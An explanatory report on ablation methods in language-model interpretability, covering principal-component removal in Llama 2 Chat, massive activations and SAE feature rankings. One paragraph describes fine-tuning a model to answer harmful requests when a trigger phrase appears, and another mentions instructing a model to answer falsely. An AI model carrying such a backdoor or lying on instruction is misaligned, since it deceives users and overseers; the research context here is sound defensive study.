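# Removing a dominant component from a language model to test what it means

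## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

In research on language models, ablation means removing part of a model's internal activity to see what changes in its output. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside neural networks, use it to test ideas about what a part means. Such an idea often starts with a pattern of activity that stands out, for example because it varies more between inputs than any other or has a larger effect on the output. Researchers compare the texts on which the pattern is strong with those on which it is weak, then give the pattern a name. The name is a guess, and removing the pattern is one way to check it.

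Sentiment is a convenient example. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave models short film reviews that break off just before the verdict. After a review with words like "incredible" and "enjoyed", a model tends to continue with something like "great"; after "horrible" and "hated", it tends towards "terrible". Suppose a researcher proposes that one pattern inside the model carries this difference. If so, removing the pattern should stop the model from favouring the right verdict, but the model should still produce grammatical English and complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". If the model also gets much worse at grammar and facts, the test shows that it needs the pattern but gives little evidence of what it needs the pattern for.

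### From text to a prediction

A language model takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, computes these probabilities.

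The model first looks up a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms what is already at a position. Neither overwrites the list. Each computes an update and adds it on, so the state at a token position is a running total:

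state after the last layer = starting list + the sum of all updates.

This running total is called the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds to it stays available to every later layer, unless a later update cancels it. In this report, a component is any part of the model's activity or weights that a researcher can single out and alter, such as one attention head or one part of the residual stream.

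At the end, the model multiplies the final state by a large matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logit for "great" is 2 higher than the logit for "terrible", then "great" is *e*², or about 7.4, times as probable, whatever the other logits are. Tigges and colleagues therefore measured sentiment by the logit difference between the right verdict and the wrong one. This measure detects shifts too small to change the word the model would produce.

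### Directions, on a sheet of graph paper

A list of several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Two dimensions are enough to show how removal works, so in this example each state is a point on a plane. The proposed sentiment direction is the arrow v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The amount of v in a state is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A favourable film review at (5, 5) has 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 units of v. A hostile one at (−1.6, −3.8) has −4.

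To ablate the direction, subtract from each state h exactly the amount of v that it contains:

h′ = h − (h · v) v.

The favourable review moves to (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), and the hostile one moves to the same point. On the paper, both slide along the arrow's direction to the line that crosses it at a right angle. Later steps in the model can't distinguish the two reviews from this state alone. A favourable restaurant review at (6.6, 3.8) also contains 7 units of v, but it moves to (2.4, −1.8), so it loses its sentiment while remaining distinct from the film reviews.

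The picture assumes that a property lies along a straight line, an assumption interpretability researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the hypothesis as an approximation that holds for some properties and fails for others.

Principal component analysis finds directions from the data alone, without anyone supplying them. Many states plotted together form a cloud of points, usually longer in one direction than in others. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction through the cloud's centre along which the points spread most. PC2 is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to PC1, and each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. PC1 is therefore the dominant component when measured by share of the variance, but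 another measure, such as effect on the output, may put a different component first.

PC1 is the direction of greatest spread in the data, and researchers decide what it means by inspecting its two ends. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, took about fifty short passages for each of nine emotion categories, averaged a model's states within each category, and computed PC1 of the nine averages. For text, the resulting axis ran from unpleasant to pleasant. The same method, applied to a network trained on recordings of brain activity, gave an axis with joy and fear on the same side, which looks more like calm against excitement.

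Researchers can also find candidate components with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network trained to rebuild each of a model's states from a few directions in a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers usually name it by looking at the texts that activate it most. To remove a feature, they subtract its direction, multiplied by its current activation, from the state. An SAE is trained to rebuild states accurately from few features, so its features, like PC1, are not selected for meaning. Quite different dictionaries can meet the training objective about equally well.

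### Decodable information and used information

Researchers intervene on a model because decoding information from its states does not show that the model uses it. A researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a state as input and predicts, say, whether the review was favourable. If the probe does well, the information is decodable, but it may be left over from earlier computation and unused by later layers. The probe may also have picked up something that merely tends to accompany sentiment.

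*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, uses the information that can be decoded from its states. Probes could tell from those states whether a word began or ended a phrase, with 85% and 83% accuracy, where always guessing the more common answer would have scored about 59%. The researchers then removed the directions such probes relied on, and BERT's accuracy at predicting words stayed at about 94%. When they instead removed the directions for coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), accuracy fell to 62%, while removing an equal number of random directions left it at 90%. Both kinds of information were easy to decode, but only part of speech seemed to matter for BERT's word predictions.

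In that experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When that word was hidden, as in BERT's own training, removing the phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, somewhat more than random removals did. The phrase boundaries are therefore perhaps better described as "barely used at this stage, for this task" than as "unused".

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the parts of the state that correspond to the objects, yet altering those parts flipped the answer. In the last layer, probes read the count easily from the same parts, but altering them no longer affected the answer.

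A single probe can mix the two cases. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down a probe for truth and falsehood in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into SAE features. They ranked the features by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's own True/False answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both flipped 13% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only by probe weight and 1% for random ones.

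Researchers therefore change the activity and watch the output. Ablation removes a component's contribution or replaces it with a value that carries no information about the current input, such as an average. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the state while the model runs. Patching copies part or all of a state from a run on one input into a run on another.

The choice among them matters because they test different things. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) both steers and ablates a direction that separates one language from another. Steering tests whether pushing along the direction is enough to change the output language, and ablation tests whether the model depends on the direction, so a positive result on one test does not settle the other.

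### Three claims that one result seems to support

Suppose the sentiment test succeeds, so the verdicts fail when the researcher removes the direction. The researcher needs separate evidence for each of three conclusions: that the component affects the output, that the effect has the proposed meaning, and that the model normally uses the component in that way.

The easiest claim to establish is that the component affects the output. The researcher compares the altered model with the intact one, and with models that have lost random parts of the same size. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an intervention can support the claim that changing this component changes this behaviour, on average, under the conditions tested. The intervention does not show whether other components could do the same job.

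Meaning is harder to establish, because several labels may fit the same result. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a direction that someone calls "honesty" after comparing texts in which the honest ones also happen to be the formal ones. The data support "formality" equally well, and only texts that separate the two can decide between them. The experiment by Tiwari and colleagues provides a real case. They removed truth-related features from a model that they had instructed to answer falsely. Of the 90 answers that flipped among 800 statements, 86 went from True to False and 4 went the other way. Accuracy did not improve, as it might have if the removal had disturbed the lying. The features seem to push consistently towards the answer "True", whether or not it is correct, so "honesty" would be the wrong name for this effect.

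The claim about normal use concerns runs without intervention, so interventions test it only indirectly. A steering vector that reliably makes a model more polite may still, as Joshi and colleagues point out, mix several concepts or work through a shortcut that the model does not normally use. Ablation is a more direct test because it removes something that was already there. But it may leave the model in a state unlike any that ordinary text produces, and if it has no effect, that may only mean that the model holds the same information elsewhere.

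Patching has the advantage of inserting values that really occurred, but it can succeed too easily. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes swapping the whole state just before a model mentions an answer. It notes that success there is close to expected, because that state has to carry whatever the next token depends on. It would be better evidence that a model normally uses a direction if the amount of that direction in untouched runs correlated with the behaviour, changes of a natural size shifted the behaviour, and both results held on new kinds of text.

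Published work often conflates these claims. Joshi and colleagues examined 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that between 47% and 54%, depending on how conventional phrases are coded, used wording stronger than the method could support. In a typical case, the abstract describes an ablation or patching result as "the circuit" for a task. Language models did most of the classifying. The study measured only wording, so it does not show that half of the findings are wrong.

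### What counts as a behavioural signature

Evidence for the first two claims depends on the kind of change the removal produces. A behavioural signature is a change in output that meets four conditions: the output stays well formed, the change recurs across inputs, the researcher predicted it beforehand, and little else changes.

The condition on form is needed because a model that produces gibberish also fails the sentiment task. Tiwari and colleagues interpreted an ablation only if the model still answered with "True" or "False", which it did every time in their main comparison. This is a reasonable check for one-word answers, but free text needs a stricter one.

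A signature is a difference that recurs. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) derived a direction for a behaviour it labels "derailing" from one half of a set of 100 items, tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. Ablating the derived direction cut derailed responses from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half and from 23 to 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction left the counts nearly unchanged, at 19 and 23, even though it altered the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses.

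Predicting the effect of a removal before running it matters because almost any change can be explained afterward. If removing a sentiment direction made reviews shorter, for example, someone could call that a loss of enthusiasm. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* planned a steering experiment with a check that the apparatus worked, and specified in advance the verdict to record if it did not. The check failed, so the paper reports the result as uninterpretable and draws no causal conclusion.

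To find out whether an ablation changes little else, a researcher has to measure the model's other behavior. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) ablates a direction through which a model's earlier answer influences its next one. It then checks how well the model predicts ordinary text, how it scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in many subjects), and how it answers each question on its own. The last check is the most relevant because if those answers changed, the ablation would have affected the answers themselves as well as the link between them.

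Barez and colleagues score this condition, specificity, by dividing the size of the effect on the target behaviour by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If sentiment accuracy drops by 30 points, grammar by 3 and factual recall by 2, the score is 30/35, or 0.86. Adding an arithmetic test on which the model loses 25 points lowers the score to 0.5, even though the removal is the same. A high score therefore means little unless one knows which controls were used.

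## A first example: removing the leading component in a Llama 2 chat model

In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) removed the leading principal components from one layer of Llama 2 7B Chat, a conversational model that Meta released in 2023. Without the first component, the model mostly gave the same answers but dropped the stock phrases around them. Without the first three, it began to discuss every option of a multiple-choice question.

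The removal was a side experiment. Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to examine a model before fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised set of texts) and predict which layers fine-tuning would change most. So they first looked for an unusual layer, then asked what its leading components did.

### Why layer 12

Liu and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to find unusual layers. CKA scores how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. It measures how alike the states are for every pair of inputs within each layer, then compares these similarities between the two layers. Suppose one layer puts questions about heat close together and far from questions about plants. The score is near 1 if the next layer does the same, even if the whole arrangement has rotated, but falls if the next layer groups the questions by length instead.

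The researchers averaged each layer's CKA with its neighbours. On Dolly, a set of instructions with written answers, the average dropped at layers 4 and 12 of the model's 32. Both drops are easy to see because the rest of the curve is nearly flat. But the whole curve lies between roughly 0.95 and 1, so layer 12 still arranges its inputs much as its neighbours do. The pattern looked very similar on other datasets. The *Spectral Insights* project page gives layers 8 to 14 as the region of greatest change for this model.

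Separate evidence suggests that such layers matter. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on data that taught it to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase appeared. After ordinary fine-tuning, 35% of its answers received the highest harmfulness score. Freezing the five layers that differed most from their neighbours reduced this to 9%, while freezing the five that differed least reduced it to 17.7%. This supports the choice of layer, but it is not evidence about what any direction within the layer means.

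They then asked which components accounted for the drop in CKA at layer 12. PC1, which explains the most variance, ordered the inputs almost identically in neighbouring layers, with a correlation close to 1. The top three components taken together matched less well at layers 4 and 12, the layers where CKA fell. The difference at layer 12 therefore seems to come from PC2 and PC3, so it is a little puzzling that removing PC1 should have a special effect there.

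### Computing and subtracting the components

The result of a principal component analysis depends on which states go into it. Liu and colleagues used the state at the last token of each prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its reply. This choice may make it less likely that PC1 merely reflects massive activations, which are very large values that often occur at the first token of the input. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) left out that position when analyzing the later Llama-3.1-8B, and PC1's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3%.

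Stack the last-token states as the rows of a matrix X, one row per prompt. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, splits it into three matrices:

X = U Σ Vᵀ.

The columns of V are the principal components v₁, v₂ and so on. Row *i* of UΣ lists how much of each component the state for prompt *i* contains. Call these amounts aᵢ₁, aᵢ₂ and so on. To remove the top K components, subtract them from that prompt's state:

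xᵢ′ = xᵢ − (aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢₖvₖ), where k = K.

This is the subtraction from the graph-paper example, done once for each component. The components are at right angles, so the order doesn't matter. If the analysis measures each amount from the average state, as principal component analysis normally does, the subtraction leaves every prompt with the average amount of the component instead of zero.

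Liu and colleagues did this with K = 1, 3 and 10, passed the edited state to the next layer and let the model continue. They turned off random sampling, so the model always produced its most probable next token. Any difference from the original reply therefore came from the edit.

The formula uses the row of U that belongs to the prompt under test, so that prompt was apparently among those used to compute the components. A stricter test would compute the components on one set of questions and test their removal on another, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* did with its two halves.

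PC1 may also not be well defined. Liu and colleagues observe that the largest eigenvalues, which give the variance along the leading components, are nearly equal. When two directions have nearly equal variance, small changes in the data can change which direction has the most variance, so a slightly different set of questions could turn PC1 into a mixture of the old PC1 and PC2. PC1 is very similar across layers, which is somewhat reassuring, but those layers processed the same inputs, so the similarity does not show that new questions would yield the same PC1.

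### What happened to the answers

The questions came from OpenBookQA, a set of 5,957 multiple-choice questions on elementary science that *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (2018) introduced. Each has four options, so guessing gets 25% right. One question, which appears in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), is whether new jeans, a steel spoon, cotton candy or a cotton hat would let the most heat through.

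A chat model tends to begin its reply to such a question with something like "Sure! Here is the response". When Liu and colleagues removed PC1 at layer 12, the model skipped this opening and answered directly. When they removed the top three components, it gave a rationale for each option and assessed whether the option was valid. Removing the top ten changed the phrasing slightly and the content hardly at all. As they removed more components, the rationales gradually got worse. The same procedure at layer 6 or layer 20 did not change the final answers.

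From this they concluded that PC1 largely determines the format of the response, and that PC2 and PC3 help to condense rationales into a conclusion. They reasoned that because the model wrote out its rationales once PC2 and PC3 were removed, those components must normally help it get from rationales to an answer.

Liu and colleagues report frequencies only for removing PC1. In that test, 87% of responses kept their meaning. Changes to the template appeared in 62% of responses and other rephrasing in 21%, while 17% were identical to the originals. They present the effects of removing three or ten components, and of editing other layers, only as a case study, so a reader can't tell whether the model started discussing every option on most questions or only on some.

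The percentages for PC1 are hard to combine because the three types of change add up to 100%, which leaves no category for the 13% of responses whose meaning changed. If all the figures describe the same responses, that 13% must be among the template changes and the rephrasings, though neither label suits an answer with a new meaning. If the breakdown covers only the 87% that kept their meaning, then template changes affected about 54% of all responses. Either way, a change of format was the most common result but far from universal.

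### How close this comes to a behavioural signature

The output seems to have stayed well formed. An answer is still good without its preamble, and the case study describes coherent rationales after the larger removals. This rules out the explanation that the edit simply broke the model.

It is less certain that little else changed. The 87% figure is encouraging, but where Liu and colleagues report it, they do not say who or what judged that two responses had the same meaning. They identified templates by matching keywords, which is a sensible way to find "Sure!" at the start of a reply but can't establish that two explanations of why a spoon conducts heat are equivalent. They also do not report accuracy on OpenBookQA before and after the removal, which would have been easy to compare because every question has a correct option. Their account of the experiment does not include effects on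 other tasks or on ordinary text either. The claim that PC1 governs form more than content therefore rests on one kind of question and an unspecified judgement of meaning.

The missing accuracy figures matter even more for PC2 and PC3. If these components carry something like "answer briefly", removing them would produce longer replies with a rationale for each option, as in the case study, but the model would choose the right option about as often as before. If they help the model reach conclusions, removing them should make it choose wrongly more often or fail to choose. The replies that Liu and colleagues describe fit both explanations. The removal was also cumulative, so PC1 was already gone when PC2 and PC3 were removed. Removing only those two might have a different effect.

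Liu and colleagues do not report having predicted these changes. They removed the components to find out what would happen, looked at the replies and then assigned the meanings. This leaves a lot of freedom in interpretation, and their descriptions of the result disagree about what PC1, the dominant component, does. According to the body of the paper, PC1 controls format, PC2 and PC3 condense rationales, and components 4 to 10 do very little. According to the project page, all of the top three condense rationales, and the other components control formatting. The abstract describes the "top principal components" as encoding the transition from rationales to conclusions and does not mention format.

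In another experiment with principal components, researchers proposed a component's meaning before testing it. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret and Improve In-Context Learning via the Lens of Input-Label Mappings*, gave the model Mistral-7B labelled examples of film reviews, but replaced the labels "positive" and "negative" with unrelated words. They translated the leading components into vocabulary words and found one that matched words about sentiment, most clearly at layer 15. They then added different amounts of this component to the model's state. As the amount increased, the score of one arbitrary label rose steadily by about 2 logits and the score of the other fell by about as much. This was steering rather than removal, but the proposed meaning came from the vocabulary words, not the altered output, and it implied which label's score should rise.

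### The comparison with other removals

Liu and colleagues report no control in which they removed random directions or made a random edit of the same size as theirs. This is the largest gap in the Llama 2 test, because without such a control it is hard to know how much of the effect is specific to PC1.

Editing at the last token of the prompt adds to the difficulty, because that is where the model settles how its reply begins. If an edit lowers the score of "Sure" just enough for another word to overtake it, the model starts differently, and every later word follows from the new start. A missing preamble could therefore come from a single changed token. A large enough random edit might do the same, in which case we would learn that the opening of a reply is easy to disturb, not that PC1 represents format.

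Removing PC1 from Llama 2 altered 83% of responses, but random edits also often change wording. The random ablation in *From Behavior to Mechanism* reworded 86 of 100 responses. The models, tasks and edits differ, so the two numbers are similar partly by luck, but the 83% alone is not evidence that PC1 is special. The 62% of responses with template changes is more informative, though there is no random baseline for it.

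Two of the results partly serve as controls. First, removing components 4 to 10 as well made little further difference, so not every additional subtraction changed the replies much. However, those components account for less variance than the top three, and subtracting them generally moves the state less. Second, the edits at layers 6 and 20 suggest that the layer matters, but the result there concerns the final answers, and removing PC1 at layer 12 mostly preserved those too. Liu and colleagues say that the effect was specific to layer 12, but they do not give the share of replies that lost their template at each of the three layers, which a like-for-like comparison would need.

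A suitable control is not difficult to run. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) edited the state at the same position, the last input token, in a Qwen model answering questions about countries. They compared every deletion with eight random changes of equal length. They also computed the direction from one wording of each question and tested it on two others.

The removal experiment is also narrow. Liu and colleagues analysed the layers of several models on several datasets, but they describe the effect on replies for one model with 7 billion parameters and name only OpenBookQA as the source of questions. They do not give the number of responses behind the percentages. If they used all 500 questions in the dataset's official test set, the 87% figure would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. With 50 questions, the margin would be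 about nine.

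## Choosing the component: why large variance need not mean importance

Researchers usually remove the component that ranks first, as PC1 did by variance in the Llama 2 test. But in the middle layers of many language models, most of the variance comes from a few tokens whose states hardly depend on the text. Information that the model uses can account for much less of the variance.

### Where candidates come from

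Researchers draw candidate components from at least six sources, and "dominant" means something different for each.

| Source | What ranks first |
|---|---|
| Principal components of raw states | The direction with the largest share of the variance across tokens |
| Principal components of concept averages | The direction with the largest share of the variance across the chosen concepts |
| Difference between two class averages | Nothing by default, since each contrast gives one direction |
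| SAE features | The feature whose removal worsens the model's predictions most |
| Singular directions of a weight matrix | The direction that the matrix stretches most |
| Parameter components | The piece of the weights that the model can least do without on a given input |

Principal component analysis can be applied to raw states or to concept averages. Raw states give every token equal weight, so a small group of tokens with extreme states can determine PC1. Averaging by concept gives each concept equal weight instead. Examples are Radwan's nine emotions and the Assistant Axis, which is PC1 of a curated set of role vectors. Averaging removes much of the variation unrelated to the concepts, but the result depends on which concepts are included. Adding several calm emotions to Radwan's nine could change which contrast becomes PC1, even with the same model.

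Taking the difference between class averages is simpler. A sentiment direction, for example, is the average state for favourable reviews minus the average for hostile ones. It includes everything that differs on average between the two sets, such as length or formality. Researchers can judge how strong a contrast is by dividing the distance between the class averages by the spread within the classes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) computes a ratio of this kind for true and false statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The ratio peaked at different layers for different kinds of statement, so it does not identify a single best layer for a truth direction.

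Candidate components can also be found from the model's weights, without running any text. A weight matrix turns one vector into another, and singular value decomposition splits it into separate paths. Each path has an input direction, an output direction and a singular value, which is the factor by which the matrix stretches inputs along that direction. A large singular value matters only if real text produces states along the input direction. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, therefore looked for the paths that a task needs. They gave GPT-2 Small sentences like "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", where the right continuation is "Jerry". They then trained a multiplier for each path, turning down as many paths as possible while keeping the model's predictions the same. With about 9% of the paths left, accuracy was 70%, against 79% for the full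 model. Keeping the paths with the largest singular values instead reproduced the model's predictions much less well.

Attention head 9.6 (head 6 in layer 9), which helps to copy the right name, is an example. Its top singular direction gives a very high value to the first token of any sequence and negligible or negative values to the rest. The seventh direction separates names, at +3.5 on average, from action words such as "went" and "gave", at −4.4. A researcher who studied only the top direction would find that it detects the start of the text, and would miss the one that separates names from action words. Ahmad and colleagues caution that they have not fully established what each direction causes, so the directions' roles are still partly a matter of interpretation.

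Parameter decomposition uses ablation in the search for components. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into small pieces that add up to the original weights, apart from a small remainder. They also trained a second network to predict the causal importance of each piece at each token. A piece with a value of 0 can be removed, wholly or partly, without changing the output, while a piece with a value of 1 must be kept. Of 38,912 pieces, 9,972 had more than a negligible average importance, and the model used about 205 of them at a typical token. On this measure, a piece's importance can range from dominant to irrelevant depending on the input.

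Braun and colleagues distinguish causal importance from how strongly a piece responds to the current state, because later parts of the model may suppress the effect of a strong response. Their importance values are approximate. When they kept only the pieces with a value above 0.5, the model's average prediction error rose from 2.71 to 3.02. They also searched for the most harmful way to remove pieces scored as unimportant. A short search changed the output moderately, but one eight times as long ruined it, so some of those pieces matter in combination.

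### How a few tokens take over the variance

Massive activations are the main reason PC1 of raw states can be so large. These values can be thousands of times the usual size, but they occur in only a few of the numbers that make up a token's state. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how they arise in the Llama and Qwen model families.

The affected tokens look ordinary at first, but then one or two early blocks write enormous values into a few of their dimensions. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in the feed-forward block of the second layer. The values stay in the residual stream because the following layers typically make updates to those dimensions that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller. In layer 31 of 32, another feed-forward block adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign, and the state returns to normal. Liu and colleagues removed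 PC1 from the chat version of this model at layer 12, which is between these two layers.

Only a few tokens get these values because of how the feed-forward block responds to them. For an affected dimension, the block's output is roughly

value written ≈ λ × (s · h)²,

where h is the token's state after rescaling, s is a fixed direction and λ is a large number that belongs to that dimension. Because of the square, a token with ten times as much of s receives a hundred times the value. All the affected dimensions share nearly the same s, so they rise together, and the ratios between them hardly vary.

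The spikes are closely linked to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention whatever they mean. An attention head must spread a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far, even when none of them holds anything useful. Many heads put most of that weight on the first token, which adds almost nothing to the head's output. The spikes help heads find such a token. Before each block, the model rescales every state to a standard length. After rescaling, (1000, 3, −2) and (1000, −4, 5) are almost identical, because the first entry is so much larger than the others. The heads therefore receive nearly the same vector from a spiking token every time.

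Sun and colleagues found that models with a different normalisation can have attention sinks but no massive activations, without predicting text any worse. So massive activations seem to be a by-product of a common model design. But a model that has learned to use them may still depend on them.

It takes very few spiking tokens to determine PC1. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a lower bound for states measured from zero, without first subtracting the average. Let M be the squared length of the first token's state and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The leading direction then accounts for at least

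M / (M + R)

of the total. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens, the first with a state of length 1,000 and the others of length 10. M is 1,000,000 and R is 99 × 100 = 9,900, so the share is at least 99%.

Subtracting the average first would not help here. In a large collection of such passages, 1% of the tokens would still lie about 1,000 units away from the rest. They would contribute 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900 to the variance, and the other tokens about 99. PC1 would again account for 99% of the variance and mostly reflect whether a token is the first in its passage.

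Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether the spike was the cause by preventing it. In Llama 3 8B, they deleted the update that the first layer's feed-forward block makes to the first token. That token's state was then at most about twice as long as the others. The attention sinks disappeared, and the states no longer collapsed towards a single direction.

### PC1 in ten language models

Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share of the variance in ten models, using encyclopedia text. In the middle layers, it ranged from 70% (Gemma-2-9B) to 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B).

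PC1's share of the variance changes a great deal with depth. In Pythia-160M, a small research model with 12 layers, it is 5% at the embedding, where the model has only looked up each token's starting list of numbers. It reaches 59% at layer 2 and 93% at layer 3, stays near that level through the middle of the network, and drops to 6% after the final normalisation, so someone who examined only the embedding or the final output would miss PC1's dominance. In versions of the model with random weights, the share stays at about 4–5% throughout, so the dominance develops during training.

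Leaving out the first token of each passage is an obvious remedy, but it works only for some models.

| Model and setting | PC1's share, all tokens | PC1's share without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, start marker added | 97% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98% | 91% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Llama normally receives a special marker before the text, and nearly all of its spikes occur on that marker. Without it, spikes evidently occur on other tokens too, and dropping one position leaves those in. The same is true of Qwen and Pythia-1.4B.

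PC1's share of the variance also depends on passage length. When Delisle and Tan cut text for Pythia-160M into pieces of 128 tokens, PC1 held 88% of the variance. With pieces of 2,049 tokens it held 33%, probably because first tokens make up a smaller share of longer pieces. Two researchers using different lengths could therefore disagree about whether the same layer of the same model has a dominant direction.

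In these models, PC1 contains little information about what a text means. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers to recognise sentiment, news topics and emotions from the models' states. Average accuracy was between 38% and 40% with PC1 alone, and between 79% and 87% with everything except PC1, which is practically the same as with the full state. In Pythia-1.4B, the amount of PC1 in a state is almost perfectly correlated with the state's length.

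Yet removing PC1 can make a model's predictions much worse. Prediction error for language models is usually measured by cross-entropy, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. When Delisle and Tan set the amount of PC1 to its overall average at every token, Llama-3.1-8B's cross-entropy rose from 2.60 to 4.61. In effect, the typical probability of the right token fell from 1 in 13 to 1 in 100 for Llama, and from 1 in 13 to about 1 in 4,600 for Qwen. Removing a random direction had almost no effect on either model.

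The researchers also set the amount of PC1 to its average at each position, so that every first token got the usual first-token value, every second token the usual second-token value, and so on. Llama's cross-entropy went back to 2.60, and GPT-2 and the two Gemma models also recovered almost completely. These models seem to depend on a large value in the right place, and that value can be the same for every text. The earlier numbers alone therefore do not show that PC1 carries something central to language, such as grammar. Qwen recovered only part of the way, to 4.44, so position alone does not determine the right value for Qwen.

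PC1 thus dominates the variance in these models, and in several of them removing it also badly damages the output, yet it carries almost no information about the content of the text. This is a problem for a removal test, because a large effect on the output is also what a researcher hopes to see when testing a proposed meaning.

### Why the most damaging features can be artefacts

Massive activations also distort rankings of SAE features by the damage that their removal causes, although this method looks safer than ranking by variance.

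The SAEs that Delisle and Tan mainly studied may use at most 64 features for each state, but nothing limits how strongly a feature can be active. Imagine a state with 60 units of PC1 and nothing else. On graph paper with PC1 along the horizontal axis, it lies at (60, 0). A single feature that points along the axis could rebuild it. Two slanted features, each with an activation of 50, do so equally well:

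50 × (0.6, 0.8) + 50 × (0.6, −0.8) = (60, 0).

The vertical parts of the two features cancel. Ablating only the first feature leaves (30, −40), so the state loses half of its PC1 and gains 40 units in a direction where it had none. Ablating both features leaves (0, 0), with no vertical error. The harm from removing one feature therefore comes partly from an imbalance that the removal created.

The vertical axis here could be any direction at right angles to PC1. A second SAE, trained on the same data from different random starting values, may learn a completely different pair. Delisle and Tan call such features tiles because several of them together cover PC1. Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its active features. Outside the Gemma family, tiles accounted for a far larger share of the total ablation damage than of the active features.

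In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most damaging features had no close match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The most damaging features were therefore much less reproducible than ordinary ones, although one would expect a part that matters to the model to appear in every run.

To test whether broken cancellation was responsible, Delisle and Tan split the contribution of each top feature into a part along PC1 and a part outside it. Removing only the outside part leaves the SAE's version of PC1 untouched. It still reproduced 88–100% of the damage in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models. Across nine models the range was wider, from 71% in Llama-3.1-8B to 107% in Gemma-2-9B. (A figure above 100% is possible because the effects of the two parts need not add up.)

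When the researchers ablated 141 features related to PC1 together in Qwen, cross-entropy rose by 7.7. Removing only the parts of those features along PC1 raised it by 6.1, and removing only the parts outside PC1 raised it by 0.7. Ablating the features as a group shows what happens when the model loses PC1, while ablating them one at a time mainly shows the effect of broken cancellation.

The distorted ranking also makes features harder to name or use. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe each top feature and another predict from the description where the feature would be active. For Pythia-1.4B, the predictions scored 0.55 or 0.67, depending on which model did which job, where 0.5 is chance. They also tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by editing five of the 50 most damaging features, but this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen.

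The main correction subtracts PC1 from every state, trains the SAE on what is left, and adds PC1 back before the state returns to the language model. The model keeps the signal that its attention sinks depend on, and the SAE no longer has to rebuild it. In the affected models, the proportion of top-50 features that recur in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Edits to the new top features switched the verb preference in 38% of cases in Pythia-1.4B, but only 7% in GPT-2 and 2% in Qwen.

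Existing SAEs can be corrected with less compute. The researcher ranks only the features whose squared cosine with PC1 is below 0.01, which excludes at most 4% of features. Between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 then recur. In GPT-2, the new top 50 cause about a seventh as much damage on average as the old top 50, so most of the apparent importance belonged to the excluded features.

Some models don't need this correction. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 87% and 92% of the most damaging features recurred without it. After correction, features also became harder to describe in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, but easier in most of the models with a strong PC1. It therefore makes sense to measure PC1's share of the variance and the recurrence of the top features before deciding whether to correct.

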